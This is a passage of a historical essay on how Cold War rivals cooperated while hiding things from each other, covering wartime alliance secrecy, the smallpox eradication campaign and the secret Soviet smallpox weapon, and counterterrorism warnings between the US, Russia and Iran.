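Britain and the United States built the atomic bomb together and did not tell the Soviet government. The Quebec agreement of August 1943 barred each country from sharing information about the bomb with anyone else without the other's consent. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the project before they used the weapon, hoping to prevent an arms race. They rejected the idea in September 1944 and agreed that someone should make sure Bohr leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians.

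Stalin already knew a good deal about the atomic bomb when Truman told him in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, and he showed little surprise. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had begun passing secrets to Soviet intelligence in Britain in 1941 and continued after he moved to Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb. Theodore Hall, a younger physicist there, also passed secrets, independently of Fuchs. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design that Fuchs had described.

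Keeping the bomb secret from Stalin did not hurt the war against Germany, because building it did not require Soviet help. Roosevelt and Churchill wanted to keep an advantage for after the war, and Stalin was trying to remove it. The secrecy slowed the Soviet project less than they had hoped, and Stalin learned from his spies what his allies were hiding from him. Telling him openly might not have prevented a Soviet bomb, though, because he would have had the same reasons to want one.

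### Guarding against a separate peace

Each side's greatest fear was that the other would make a separate peace with Germany. The allies had promised in writing not to, but Stalin's 1939 pact with Hitler had shown how quickly he could change direction, and the Soviets remembered that Britain and France had made a deal with Hitler at Munich in 1938. In November 1942 the Americans made a deal with Admiral François Darlan, a senior official of the French government that collaborated with Germany, to end French opposition to the Allied landings in North Africa. This gave the Soviets reason to fear that the Americans might also bargain with a German general.

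At Casablanca in January 1943, Roosevelt announced that the Allies would accept only the unconditional surrender of Germany, Italy and Japan. This made a separate deal harder, because a German envoy who wanted to keep some territory, or to save part of the army for use against the other ally, would have nothing to negotiate. It also gave the alliance an agreed end point at a time when Stalin still had no second front. Critics have long argued that the demand prolonged the war by giving Germans who opposed Hitler little reason to act. The allies could also still suspect each other, and during 1943 rumours circulated of contacts between Soviet and German agents in Stockholm. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin was serious about these contacts.

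The hardest test of the rule came in March 1945, when Karl Wolff, the senior SS general in Italy, offered to discuss the surrender of German forces there. Allen Dulles, who ran American intelligence in Bern, Switzerland, met him on 8 March. The western allies informed Moscow a few days later, and Molotov asked to send Soviet officers. American officials refused, saying that these were only preliminary talks about a military surrender to western commanders. They also doubted that the Soviets would admit American officers to similar talks on the eastern front.

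Molotov then demanded an end to the talks. On 3 April Stalin wrote to Roosevelt that the Germans had agreed to open the western front in exchange for easier peace terms. Roosevelt replied that he bitterly resented such "vile misrepresentations" by Stalin's informers. Stalin answered that the Germans were fighting hard for an obscure railway junction in Czechoslovakia while giving up major cities in western Germany almost without resistance.

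His observation was accurate, but it had a simpler explanation than a secret deal. Many German soldiers were terrified of Soviet captivity and preferred to surrender to the Americans or the British. The German forces in Italy surrendered unconditionally on 29 April with a Soviet officer present, and the ceasefire took effect on 2 May, less than a week before the end of the war in Europe.

The western allies had kept to the promised terms, but Stalin had no way to see this from Moscow. Admitting a few Soviet officers to the talks in March would have risked very little and might have spared the alliance one of its worst quarrels. Stalin might still have suspected that another meeting was taking place elsewhere. The Americans also had some reason to fear that delay would lose them the surrender, although the talks dragged on for seven weeks anyway.

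### The promise to fight Japan

The Soviet Union signed a neutrality pact with Japan in April 1941, and both sides observed it for most of the war. The pact also helped the Americans, because nearly half of all Lend-Lease cargo crossed the Pacific in Soviet-operated ships, which the Japanese navy sometimes stopped but generally let through. Drent notes that Moscow rejected American requests to bomb Japan from Soviet territory because it did not want to fight on two fronts.

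At Tehran, Stalin said he would join the war against Japan once Germany had lost. At the Yalta conference in February 1945, he set a deadline of two or three months after the German surrender. In return, Roosevelt and Churchill accepted Soviet claims to southern Sakhalin, the Kuril Islands and special rights in Manchuria. The Soviet Union declared war on 8 August 1945, three months to the day after Germany's surrender took effect, and invaded Manchuria within hours.

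Stalin kept this promise when relations with the West were already poor. It had a clear date, anyone could see whether he had honoured it, and keeping it brought him territory he wanted. By August the Americans needed his help less. They had dropped the first atomic bomb two days before he declared war on Japan, and some officials hoped Japan would surrender before the Soviets could claim a share of the victory.

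### The end of the alliance

Poland divided the allies long before Germany surrendered. In April 1943 the Germans announced that they had found the graves of thousands of Polish officers in the Katyn forest. The Soviet secret police had shot them in 1940, but Moscow blamed the Germans. When the Polish government in London asked the Red Cross to investigate, Moscow broke off relations with it. British officials privately thought the Soviets were probably guilty but kept quiet because Britain still needed the Red Army.

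By early 1945 Soviet troops held nearly all of Poland, and Stalin had recognised a communist-controlled government there. At Yalta he agreed to add other Polish leaders to that government and to hold free elections. The agreement was vague, and the three powers soon disagreed about how much of the existing government had to change. In March Soviet security forces invited 16 leaders of the Polish underground to talks and arrested them. Truman, who had become president when Roosevelt died on 12 April, told Molotov sharply on 23 April that the Soviet Union must carry out its agreements. In July the United States and Britain recognised a somewhat broader Polish government, but communists still held the real power and rigged the election of January 1947.

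On 12 May 1945, four days after the German surrender took effect, American officials suspended Lend-Lease to the Soviet Union and even turned back ships already at sea. Truman reversed part of the order within days, and goods for the coming war with Japan continued to flow. Stalin complained to Roosevelt's former adviser Harry Hopkins that the way aid had been cut was brutal. The decision probably had more to do with the law than with any attempt to punish him, since Congress had approved Lend-Lease only for the war. Washington ended aid to Britain just as abruptly in August, after Japan's defeat.

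The two governments had also failed to agree on aid for reconstruction. Harrison lists three Soviet requests for a long-term American loan: $1 billion in February 1944, $6 billion in January 1945 and $1 billion that August. Washington said it had lost the August request while moving files between offices. Harrison blames both sides for the failure. Congress was losing patience with unconditional aid, while the Soviets expected a postwar slump to leave America desperate for customers and thought they could drive a hard bargain.

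In May 1945, within weeks of the Allies' joint victory over Germany, Churchill asked his military planners to study a war against the Soviet Union. Their plan, *Operation Unthinkable*, was for a surprise attack on 1 July to secure a "square deal" for Poland, with some rearmed German troops on the western side. The planners found that Soviet divisions greatly outnumbered those of the West. The chiefs of staff did not support an attack, and advised in June that Britain could not count on a quick or limited success. Churchill then asked how Britain might defend itself if the Americans went home.

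### Did the alliance have to end when it did?

One explanation is that the alliance ended because Germany was defeated. The quarrels of 1942 and 1943 were at least as serious as those of 1945. Western leaders stopped convoys to the Soviet Union during the fighting around Stalingrad, postponed the second front twice, and had good reason to think that the Soviets had murdered thousands of Polish prisoners. The alliance survived all of this because neither side could risk facing Germany without the other. Once Germany was beaten, much smaller grievances were enough to push them apart.

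On the other reading, leaders' choices between 1943 and 1945 broke the alliance earlier than necessary. Western leaders could have admitted Soviet officers to the talks with Wolff, settled the loan while Roosevelt was alive, or wound down Lend-Lease with some warning. Stalin could have left the Polish underground leaders alone. He showed restraint elsewhere. Finland kept an elected government and its independence, although it had fought on Germany's side, and Soviet troops left Austria in 1955. So he had other options in Poland, even if Poland, on the invasion route from Germany, mattered more to him than either of those countries.

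The two readings are hard to separate, because most of these choices came after the danger had begun to recede. In 1942 Roosevelt would hardly have stopped supplies without warning, and Stalin would have been foolish to arrest Poles whom his allies supported. The end of the threat seems the better explanation for why the rivals stopped making sacrifices for each other. It doesn't explain why they became enemies so quickly, which probably had more to do with the decisions. Both sides had agreed that the war would end with unconditional surrender, but they had no comparable agreement on Poland. The Red Army, which the Poles had refused to admit in 1939, was in Poland by 1945, and neither the Poles nor the British and Americans had the means to remove it.

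## How did the Cold War rivals eradicate smallpox, and what did they hide?

The Soviet Union and its allies walked out of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, soon after it was founded in 1948, complaining that it did too little for eastern Europe. Stalin's successors brought the country back, and in May 1958 a Soviet delegation attended the WHO's annual assembly for the first time, in Minneapolis. There Viktor Zhdanov, the deputy health minister, proposed a worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox.

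The campaign found the last natural case of smallpox in 1977. The United States gave more money than any other country, the Soviet Union donated most of the vaccine, and an American ran the effort with Soviet help. During the same years, the Soviet military was secretly preparing smallpox for use as a weapon.

### Zhdanov's proposal

The most common form of smallpox killed about a third of those who caught it. Vaccination had driven the disease out of Europe and North America by the middle of the twentieth century, but countries there had to keep vaccinating because travellers could bring it back. The Soviet Union had ended its own outbreaks by 1936 but still recorded hundreds of imported cases a year, because it had long borders with infected countries such as Iran and Afghanistan.

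Erez Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010) describes how Zhdanov began by quoting Thomas Jefferson, who had predicted in 1806 that future nations would know smallpox only from history. Zhdanov argued that one coordinated campaign would cost much less than vaccinating at home forever. He thought five years of compulsory vaccination in the infected countries would nearly eliminate the disease, and he offered 25 million doses of vaccine a year.

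The WHO's director-general had suggested something similar in 1953. According to the Science History Institute, the Americans thought the idea too expensive and complicated, and the Soviets, who were boycotting the WHO, said nothing.

Zhdanov's proposal did little better at first. The United States was already backing a WHO campaign against malaria. The Soviets had no role in that campaign and saw it as a bid for influence in poor countries, a view Manela thinks was largely right. American delegates stayed silent on smallpox, and in 1959 the assembly adopted the goal of eradicating it without setting aside any money. Miller, Barrett and Henderson's *Control and Eradication* puts spending on malaria eradication at more than $2 billion. The smallpox programme got between $100,000 and $200,000 a year, which paid for one medical officer in Geneva and four people in the field.

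Governments were supposed to run and pay for their own campaigns, and some managed it. Miller and colleagues count about 30 countries that stopped transmission in the seven years after the 1959 vote. But India announced a mass campaign in 1963 and then ran short of donated vaccine. Local officials had quotas to fill, so they vaccinated the same schoolchildren repeatedly and missed children who weren't in school. Nobody could measure progress, because health services were reporting only about one case in a hundred.

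### Johnson's change of course

By the early 1960s the malaria campaign was failing because mosquitoes were becoming resistant to DDT, the insecticide it depended on. Smallpox looked easier to eradicate to American epidemiologists because it had no animal host and nearly everyone who caught it developed a visible rash. A scare at home also helped the case for eradication. A boy with smallpox flew from Brazil to New York and took a train to Toronto, and health officials across the north-eastern states had to deal with the alarm.

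President Lyndon Johnson's staff were separately looking for something cheap and uncontroversial to announce, because the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poor countries and the United Nations had declared 1965 International Cooperation Year. On 18 May 1965 Johnson said that the United States would work with other countries to make smallpox "a thing of the past by 1975". Officials gave Americans a different reason for the effort, with one arguing that "the best breeding place for Communism is disease and poverty".

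Johnson did not promise a specific sum in his statement. The WHO's director-general, Marcolino Candau, feared that a second failure after malaria would ruin the organisation's credibility, and he wanted the Americans to take responsibility for the smallpox campaign. His officials insisted that Washington lend them Donald Henderson, a government epidemiologist, to lead it. Candau then asked for $2.4 million for 1967, as part of an unusually large budget increase. Manela thinks he expected the rich countries to refuse, and they did try to cap the budget. Delegates from poor countries passed the increase by only a few votes.

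### How the campaign worked

When the intensified programme began in January 1967, smallpox was still infecting 10 to 15 million people a year and killing 1.5 to 2 million. The WHO had first planned to vaccinate 80% of the people in infected areas. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* gives the standard formula behind such targets. If each patient would infect an average of *R* others in a population without immunity, the disease dies out once more than 1 − 1/*R* of the population is immune. If *R* were 5, for example, the threshold would be 80%, because four of the five people each patient would have infected are already immune.

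The formula assumes that people mix evenly, but the people vaccinators missed tended to live near one another. Some Indian districts reached 90% coverage and still had outbreaks in slums and remote villages.

Henderson's teams moved towards surveillance and containment, also called ring vaccination. Searchers went through villages and markets looking for people with the rash. When they found a patient, they isolated the person, vaccinated everyone living nearby and watched for new cases, repeating the process around each one. This worked because smallpox spread slowly. Infected people could go up to 17 days without feeling ill or infecting anyone, and by the time they became contagious they usually felt too ill to travel.

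Freeze-dried vaccine and a new two-pronged needle made the work much easier. The vaccine survived in hot places without refrigeration. The needle stretched each vial to four times as many people, cost half a cent and could be boiled and reused hundreds of times. The Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox* says a villager could learn to use it in 15 minutes. Seventeen of the 21 countries in the west and central African programme were free of smallpox within two years.

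The virus could still return from any country that lagged behind. It spread back into Botswana from South Africa, and refugees carried it back into Bangladesh around the time of the war of independence. By late 1973 it remained in Bangladesh, India, Nepal, Pakistan and Ethiopia. The search teams there became more military in style, and some used force. Manela describes an American doctor whose team broke into a tribal leader's home in India at night and vaccinated him after a violent struggle.

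Fighting and refugees then took the virus from Ethiopia into Somalia, where a hospital cook, Ali Maow Maalin, became the last person to catch it naturally, in October 1977. A year later, a leak from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, killed a medical photographer named Janet Parker. An international commission certified eradication in December 1979, after two years of searching found no further natural cases, and the WHO's assembly declared it in May 1980.

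### The dispute over weak vaccine

The Soviet Union supplied nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion vaccine doses used in the campaign. No other country could make that many, so Henderson needed Soviet goodwill from the start. He lacked it at first because Soviet officials thought a Russian should lead a campaign their country had proposed. At their first meeting, Dmitry Venediktov, who headed the Soviet delegation, told Henderson that the Soviets had checked him out and judged him an honest scientist. Venediktov could promise vaccine for only one year at a time, but he added that Henderson could rely on a Soviet factory to meet its quota.

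Some of the vaccine was too weak to protect people. *Smallpox Eradication*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how Henderson raised the problem privately with Soviet officials. He had visited Moscow in July 1967, and he worked with Soviet specialists on quality controls for their factories. In October 1968 he advised a senior WHO colleague that such problems could be "resolved quietly and effectively" and should not be discussed openly.

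The secrecy carried some risk, because a health worker who didn't know that a batch was weak would send people away unprotected. But the campaign might have lost more than four-fifths of its vaccine if it had complained publicly, since the Soviet government had joined largely to show off its record in public health. The dispute was also easier to settle than most between the two powers, because a laboratory could measure the strength of a vaccine sample. Experts from the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada, Britain and the Netherlands wrote a shared manual for making and testing the vaccine. In return, Henderson always credited the Soviet Union with starting the campaign.

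### What it cost and who gained

Most published figures come from the official history that Frank Fenner, Henderson and three colleagues wrote for the WHO in 1988. Later writers quote different totals from it because they count different things.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $98 million | International assistance, 1967–79 |
| $200 million | Spending by the infected countries themselves |
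| $298 million | Both together, or about $23 million a year |
| $64 million | Contributions in cash or in kind, apparently without the WHO's own budget |
| $32 million | The American contribution |

Manela puts the programme's total cost at $98 million, although this leaves out what the infected countries spent. He says about a third of it came through the budgets of the WHO and other international organisations. The rest comes to about $65 million, which probably explains CSIS's figure of $64 million. He puts direct American payments at $25 million, so CSIS's figure of $32 million may include America's share of the WHO's budget. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of the official history, gives the original 1966 estimate as $48.5 million over ten years, about half the eventual total.

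The dollar totals understate the Soviet contribution. CSIS says that $28 million of the $64 million came from countries other than the two superpowers. If the Americans gave $25 million of the rest, that leaves only about $11 million for the Soviet Union, or less than one cent for each dose it supplied. The Soviet Union sent about 1.4 billion of those doses directly to infected countries, some before 1967, so the international programme's accounts probably omitted much of their value.

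CSIS estimates that the United States had been spending $15 to 20 million a year to control smallpox at home. At that rate, it recovered its $32 million outlay in about two years. Some of the saving came early, because American doctors stopped routinely vaccinating children in 1972, when the risk of an imported case had fallen.

That estimate of the payback is cautious. The Center for Global Development reports that 14.2 million vaccinations cost the United States $92.8 million in 1968. With indirect costs, such as time off work, the total was about $150 million a year. Saving that much would have repaid the $32 million US contribution in under three months. The vaccine also killed nine Americans that year, when the country had no smallpox. The same publication repeats a claim that the United States now recovers its contribution every 26 days. That would require savings of about $450 million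 a year, more than the publication's own estimate for all industrialised countries in the late 1960s, so the claim probably overstates the savings for that period.

### Why was the money so hard to raise?

Barrett treats eradication as a weakest-link task, but his model complicates the table in the first section. When other countries vaccinate more people, fewer infected travellers arrive, so each government has less reason to vaccinate its own people. The last infected country faces the lowest risk from abroad, so it may have the weakest reason to finish.

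Barrett (2004), in *Eradication versus control*, notes that the WHO has no power to compel a last country that would lose by finishing.

Infected countries probably didn't have to be compelled to eliminate smallpox, because they had a great deal to gain. Barrett estimates that India gained about as much as the United States did, roughly $150 million a year, while the extra cost of eliminating the disease in India was about $17 million. Other estimates of India's losses from smallpox are several times higher. India had already tried to eliminate the disease and failed because its health services lacked the skills and organisation, so it mainly needed help.

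Paying for that help should also have been easy. Barrett discounts future savings at 3% a year, which makes a permanent annual saving worth about 33 times its yearly amount. The United States saved $150 million a year, worth $5 billion. That was 50 times the roughly $100 million that all donors gave, so the United States would have gained even by paying the whole international bill alone. The world saved $1.35 billion a year, worth $45 billion, or 450 times that bill.

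Elsewhere Barrett gives a ratio of only 90 to 1. A discount rate of 5% and the full $298 million would produce about that number, although he may have reached it differently. The worldwide saving is also rough, because about $1 billion of it comes from an estimate of lost work and lives in poor countries, extrapolated from India. But even if the true benefit had been a tenth as large, the campaign would have been an excellent investment.

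Donors still gave little cash, less than $200,000 a year combined for the first seven years. Sweden eventually covered much of the shortage, but the campaign was short of money until the end. Barrett suggests that the United States held back partly because it hoped others would contribute and thought it fair that they should. He also points out that the benefits were spread thinly among taxpayers, so no group within any country had a strong reason to lobby for the programme.

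His second explanation is useful because it doesn't depend on rivalry. American voters would barely have noticed the saving, and the people dying of smallpox couldn't vote in US elections. Governments had also learned from the malaria campaign's failure to distrust promises of eradication. Barrett's ratios are calculated as if the smallpox campaign were certain to succeed, which a sensible finance ministry in 1967 wouldn't have assumed.

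### Cooperation for the sake of competition

People who worked on the campaign often describe it as a time when the superpowers put their differences aside. Henderson called it a "Cold War victory" and recalled only one real failure in the collaboration. The Soviet co-author of the final report refused to let Henderson's staff print a phrase they had adopted from the dissident novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn about the "final inch" of a task.

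In the archives, Manela finds a more fragile relationship than Henderson remembered. He also argues that the rivalry helped produce the cooperation. The Soviet Union proposed eradication partly to challenge American leadership in world health. The Americans ignored the proposal because of the rivalry, then joined when they needed to repair their image. Each government wanted poor countries to admire its science. The WHO made cooperation easier because it could take official credit, which neither superpower would have conceded to the other.

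Manela thinks it also helped that leaders in Moscow and Washington paid little attention to the programme once they had approved it. This left the work to doctors and middle-ranking officials, who agreed on what a modern health service should do even if they agreed on little else. Neither government could easily use smallpox vaccine to pressure a poor country, as Johnson had tried to pressure India with food aid.

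Manela's account explains the timing better than shared danger alone does, because the Americans did not support Zhdanov in 1958, when the medical and financial arguments were already strong. Competition for prestige also explains the delay. If smallpox killed people at the 1967 rate throughout, more than ten million died between the assembly's vote in 1959 and its decision to fund the campaign properly in 1966. An earlier start might not have saved most of them, because the new needle and the method of containing outbreaks came later, but better reporting and more vaccine would have helped.

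### The Soviet smallpox weapon

Manela notes that the Soviet Union kept developing smallpox as a weapon while it worked to eradicate the disease. The fullest insider account came from Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the Soviet agency that ran much of the biological weapons programme behind a civilian front. He moved to the United States in 1992 and published *Biohazard* in 1999. By his account, the military stored about 20 tonnes of weaponised smallpox, and its preferred strain came from a 1967 outbreak in India, where Soviet specialists had collected it while helping to fight the disease.

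Some experts distrust Alibek's more dramatic claims, and the estimate of the stockpile's size rests largely on his word. But Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the wider programme in 1992, so its existence is not in doubt.

An outbreak in 1971 may have come from a test of a Soviet smallpox weapon. That summer a fisheries scientist fell ill on a research ship in the Aral Sea and brought smallpox home to Aralsk, a port in Soviet Kazakhstan. Ten people caught it, and three of them, all unvaccinated, died. The authorities isolated hundreds of people and vaccinated almost 50,000 within weeks. They did not tell the WHO, although its rules required governments to report smallpox promptly.

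The ship had sailed near Vozrozhdeniya Island, where the Soviet military tested biological weapons in the open air. In 2001 Pyotr Burgasov, who had been a deputy health minister at the time, told a Moscow newspaper that the military had released 400 grams of smallpox there and that the ship had come too close. The following year the Monterey Institute, an American research centre, published a translation of the secret Soviet report on the outbreak. The Soviet investigators had concluded that the scientist caught the disease at one of the ports where the ship called, but she later said she had never gone ashore.

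Researchers still disagree about the cause. All three victims died of a rare form of smallpox that causes heavy bleeding, which the American physician Alan Zelicoff took as a sign of an unusually dangerous strain. Henderson and others were unconvinced, since a few deaths among unvaccinated people can't show that a strain is unusually dangerous. No one else on the ship fell ill, and smallpox was still circulating in Afghanistan, so a traveller could have carried it to the region. A weapons test seems more likely, given Burgasov's statement and the ship's route, but it remains unproven without virus from the outbreak to compare with the military strain.

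Whatever caused the outbreak, the Soviet government contained it effectively but kept it quiet to protect a military secret. If an infected passenger had left Aralsk by train before doctors recognised the disease, health officials elsewhere would have had no warning.

The following year the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which it had helped to draft. The treaty, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The United States had already renounced such weapons in 1969. The treaty did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After signing, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme, setting up Biopreparat within about two years.

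This was concealed defection from the biological weapons treaty, not from the eradication campaign. The Soviet Union delivered the vaccine it had promised the WHO, but it kept making biological weapons after promising the treaty's other members that it would give them up.

### The last two official stocks

In the 1970s, dozens of laboratories held samples of smallpox virus. The WHO asked them to destroy the samples or hand them over, and the Birmingham death made the request more urgent. By 1984 only two official stocks remained, at the Centers for Disease Control in Atlanta and at a research institute in Moscow. In 1994 Russia moved its collection to Vector, a laboratory near Novosibirsk that had worked on the smallpox weapon.

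The WHO's assembly planned to have both stocks destroyed in the 1990s but repeatedly postponed the date. In 2002 it let the two countries keep their stocks for approved research. It has since reaffirmed that it wants the stocks destroyed eventually, but it has not set a new deadline.

Those who want to destroy the official stocks of smallpox virus argue that an accident could restart the disease in a population with little immunity. They add that scientists have already read the virus's genetic code and developed safer vaccines and two antiviral drugs. Those who want to keep the stocks answer that researchers still need live virus to test treatments, because there are no smallpox patients to try them on. They also argue that destroying the official stocks would do nothing about secret ones. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials from the 1950s in a government laboratory near Washington, and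 at least two contained live virus. Canadian researchers have since built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA fragments ordered commercially. Destroying the official stocks would therefore no longer guarantee that smallpox was gone.

The WHO is supposed to decide when the last smallpox virus stocks will be destroyed. It still had no agreed date in January 2025, when the United States, one of the two countries that hold the stocks, gave notice that it would leave the organisation a year later. The question remains unsettled in 2026.

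### Why did the cheating not stop the campaign?

The secret weapons programme did not hinder the eradication work in the field. Soviet factories kept sending vaccine, laboratories could test whether it worked, and the virus stored under guard infected nobody in India or Ethiopia. Stalin's pact with Hitler, by contrast, had directly helped the common enemy. A leak from the weapons programme could have harmed the eradication campaign, and one may have caused the outbreak at Aralsk, but local doctors stopped that outbreak.

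The Soviet Union also had good reasons to finish the campaign while it was cheating. Imported cases were expensive, and success brought prestige. Its smallpox weapon became more dangerous as the campaign succeeded, because countries that stopped vaccinating would have fewer immune people each year. There is no good evidence that Moscow supported eradication for this reason, and Zhdanov's proposal makes sense without that motive. But because eradication made the weapon more dangerous, the military had nothing to gain by obstructing the campaign.

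It also mattered that American officials knew little about the Soviet work on smallpox until defectors began describing it in 1989, though they had some suspicions about Soviet biological weapons. If they had learned of the smallpox work in 1972, they might well have kept vaccinating American children, and much of the saving that justified the campaign would have disappeared. Congress would also have had a strong argument for cutting the campaign's funding. In March 1980 the United States publicly questioned Moscow about a suspicious anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, but the last natural case of smallpox had occurred more than two years earlier.

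The campaign's agreed goal was easier to check than the promise to give up biological weapons. Health workers could search villages for people with the distinctive rash and offer rewards for reports of new cases. Finding no cases for two years was strong evidence that the disease had stopped spreading. Inspectors had no comparable way to look for hidden virus in a closed Soviet military laboratory, and certification didn't require them to.

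The cheating was still causing problems decades later. After the terrorist attacks of 2001, American officials worried that a hostile government or group might have obtained smallpox from the old Soviet programme. Although no one had caught the disease since 1978, the United States bought enough vaccine for its entire population and began vaccinating soldiers again.

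## Do rivals warn each other of terrorist attacks, and are they believed?

The United States, Russia and Iran have all suffered attacks by jihadist groups such as Islamic State. American and Russian intelligence services have sometimes warned a rival about a suspected terrorist or a planned attack, even when relations were very bad. Sending a warning is less demanding than supplying tanks was in wartime, but the recipient has to decide whether to believe the warning and then stop the attack.

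### What a warning contains and what it gives away

An ideal warning would tell the recipient who is planning an attack, and where, when and how it will happen. Intelligence services seldom know all of this, and they may leave out part of what they do know. If only four people have discussed attacking a building, naming it may reveal that one of them is an informer or that somebody is reading their messages. The recipient might accidentally reveal this to the plotters. A hostile government could also use the clue to work out what else the sender can intercept. Officials and experts told The Washington Post that, for this reason, the United States rarely names a specific target when it warns an adversary.

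Where possible, American agencies hand over a "tear line", a short unclassified version of the intelligence that omits anything identifying its source. This protects the source, but the recipient can't easily check the claim, as Stalin found with Churchill's disguised warning in 1941.

### The American duty to warn

American agencies had accepted some duty to warn people in danger for decades, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a "Duty to Warn" Endangered Persons* (2015). They put more weight on it after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998. In July 2015 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, made it a formal rule in Intelligence Community Directive 191, *Duty to Warn*. Under the directive, an agency with "credible and specific" information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping must warn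 the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting them. The victim can be a foreigner, and the target can be a building or other place.

One senior officer confirms that the information meets the standard, and a different one decides whether to waive the duty. An agency may stay silent in these cases:

- The victim already knows about the threat.
- The victim is in danger only because they are taking part in an armed conflict.
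- The agency reasonably believes that the victim is a terrorist, drug trafficker or other violent criminal.
- A warning would unduly endanger American personnel, sources or operations, or those of a foreign partner that supplied the information.
- The agency has no reasonable way to reach the victim.

If none of these exceptions applies and the agency is unsure whether the information is good enough, it should warn. It can do so anonymously if that is the only way to protect a source.

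The directive contains no exception for hostile governments. But it gives nobody a legal right to a warning, and its exception for sources leaves officials considerable discretion. Its main effect is probably to make warning the default, so that an official who learns of a plot in Moscow needs a reason to keep quiet, when otherwise they might need a reason to help Russia.

### Five warnings

| Sender and recipient | Date of warning | Content | Recipient's response | Outcome |
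|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia to the United States | March 2011 | Tamerlan Tsarnaev was an Islamist who planned to join militants in Russia | The FBI investigated, found no link to terrorism and asked for more information | Tsarnaev and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon in April 2013 |
| United States to Russia | By mid-December 2017 | A plot to bomb crowded places in St Petersburg | Russia detained seven suspects | No attack |
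| United States to Russia | By late December 2019 | A plot to attack St Petersburg over the New Year holiday | Russia detained two suspects | No attack |
| United States to Iran | Probably late December 2023 | Islamic State was preparing an attack in Iran | Unclear | Bombers killed at least 95 people in Kerman on 3 January 2024 |
| United States to Russia | 6 March 2024 | Islamic State might attack Crocus City Hall, near Moscow | Russia tightened security for a time, and President Vladimir Putin publicly dismissed Western warnings | Gunmen killed 144 people there on 22 March |

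### Boston

Russia's 2011 warning was about a danger to Russia. The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, wrote to the FBI about Tsarnaev, a young man of Chechen descent living in the Boston area, and his mother. It alleged that both followed radical Islam and that he was preparing to join unspecified "bandit underground groups" in Dagestan and Chechnya. The FSB supplied phone numbers, email addresses and two wrong birth dates, and asked the FBI for information in return, including about any travel by Tsarnaev to Russia.

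According to a joint review by four American inspectors general (Office of Inspector General, 2014), an FBI agent then searched databases, visited Tsarnaev's former college and interviewed him and his parents, but didn't ask about any plans to go to Russia. The FBI closed the inquiry in June. The agent's supervisor thought the Russian information "wasn't enough", so the FBI wrote to the FSB in August and October to ask for more. The reviewers found no evidence that the FSB replied to either letter before the bombing. The FSB did write to the CIA in September, but sent essentially the same information as in March.

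Russia had also secretly recorded a phone call in 2011 in which Tsarnaev vaguely discussed jihad with his mother, but it shared the details only after the bombing. According to WBUR's *Russia Caught Bomb Suspect On Wiretap* (2013), the call might have justified a more thorough FBI investigation.

The FBI also failed to tell the FSB that Tsarnaev flew to Moscow in January 2012, although the FSB had asked to be told of such travel. He stayed in Russia for six months. A border officer in Boston most likely told the FBI agent about the flight, but the FBI's representative in Moscow, who would have dealt with the Russians, didn't hear of it. The representative later called the trip "huge" and said the FBI would normally have reopened the inquiry and asked the FSB what Tsarnaev was doing there.

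The reviewers thought it impossible to know what would have happened if officials had judged differently. Even a fuller Russian file might have misled the FBI, because American agencies had concluded that Tsarnaev was a greater threat to Russia than to the United States, according to The Irish Times' *Russia 'withheld' intelligence on Tsarnaev, report concludes*.

### St Petersburg

The American tip of 2017 led to arrests. On 15 December the FSB announced it had detained seven suspected members of Islamic State, and Russian officials said the group had planned to bomb Kazan Cathedral and other crowded places in St Petersburg. RFE/RL's *Kremlin Says CIA Helped Russia Thwart Terrorist Attacks In St. Petersburg* reports the FSB's claim that the suspects took orders from abroad through the messaging app Telegram and kept weapons and explosives in a flat. On 17 December Putin called President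 Donald Trump to thank him and promised to pass on any threats to Americans. At the time, the two governments were quarrelling over Russian interference in the 2016 American election, Ukraine and arms control.

The same thing happened two years later (Khurshudyan, 2019, *Putin thanks Trump for U.S. intel that foiled possible attack*). On 27 December 2019 the FSB detained two Russians and credited information from its "American partners". The alleged targets were the same cathedral and a shopping centre, and Putin again called Trump to thank him.

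Neither government published the tips. Three of the suspects from 2017 denied the charges and claimed that someone had planted weapons on them, so it is uncertain how close they were to an attack. But both governments agreed that the CIA had sent information and that Russia had used it.

### Kerman

Three weeks after Islamic State bombed a crowd in Kerman, an American official disclosed that Washington had privately warned Iran of an attack by the group's Afghan branch. The crowd had gathered to commemorate Qasem Soleimani, an Iranian general whom an American drone had killed four years earlier. ClickOrlando's *US warned Iran that ISIS-K was preparing attack* (2024) quotes the unnamed official, who cited the duty to warn but didn't explain how the message reached Tehran, with which Washington had no diplomatic relations. Iran International's *Iran Ignored US Warnings Of Impending ISIS Attack*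 (2024) puts the warning more than a week before the bombing.

Bertrand notes in *US secretly warned Iran before ISIS terror attack* that American officials were at the time blaming Iran for a rise in attacks on US personnel by militias allied with Iran. Other officials told The Washington Post that the intelligence was specific enough that it might have helped Iran stop the bombers. These accounts all come from the American side, which had an interest in showing that it had done its part. They don't establish who in Iran received the message or whether anyone acted on it.

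### Crocus City Hall

In March 2024, the United States told Russia that Crocus City Hall was a possible target, according to American officials who spoke to The Washington Post. One official said the warning also mentioned plans to attack a synagogue. The next day, the American embassy publicly advised Americans to avoid concerts and other large gatherings in Moscow for 48 hours.

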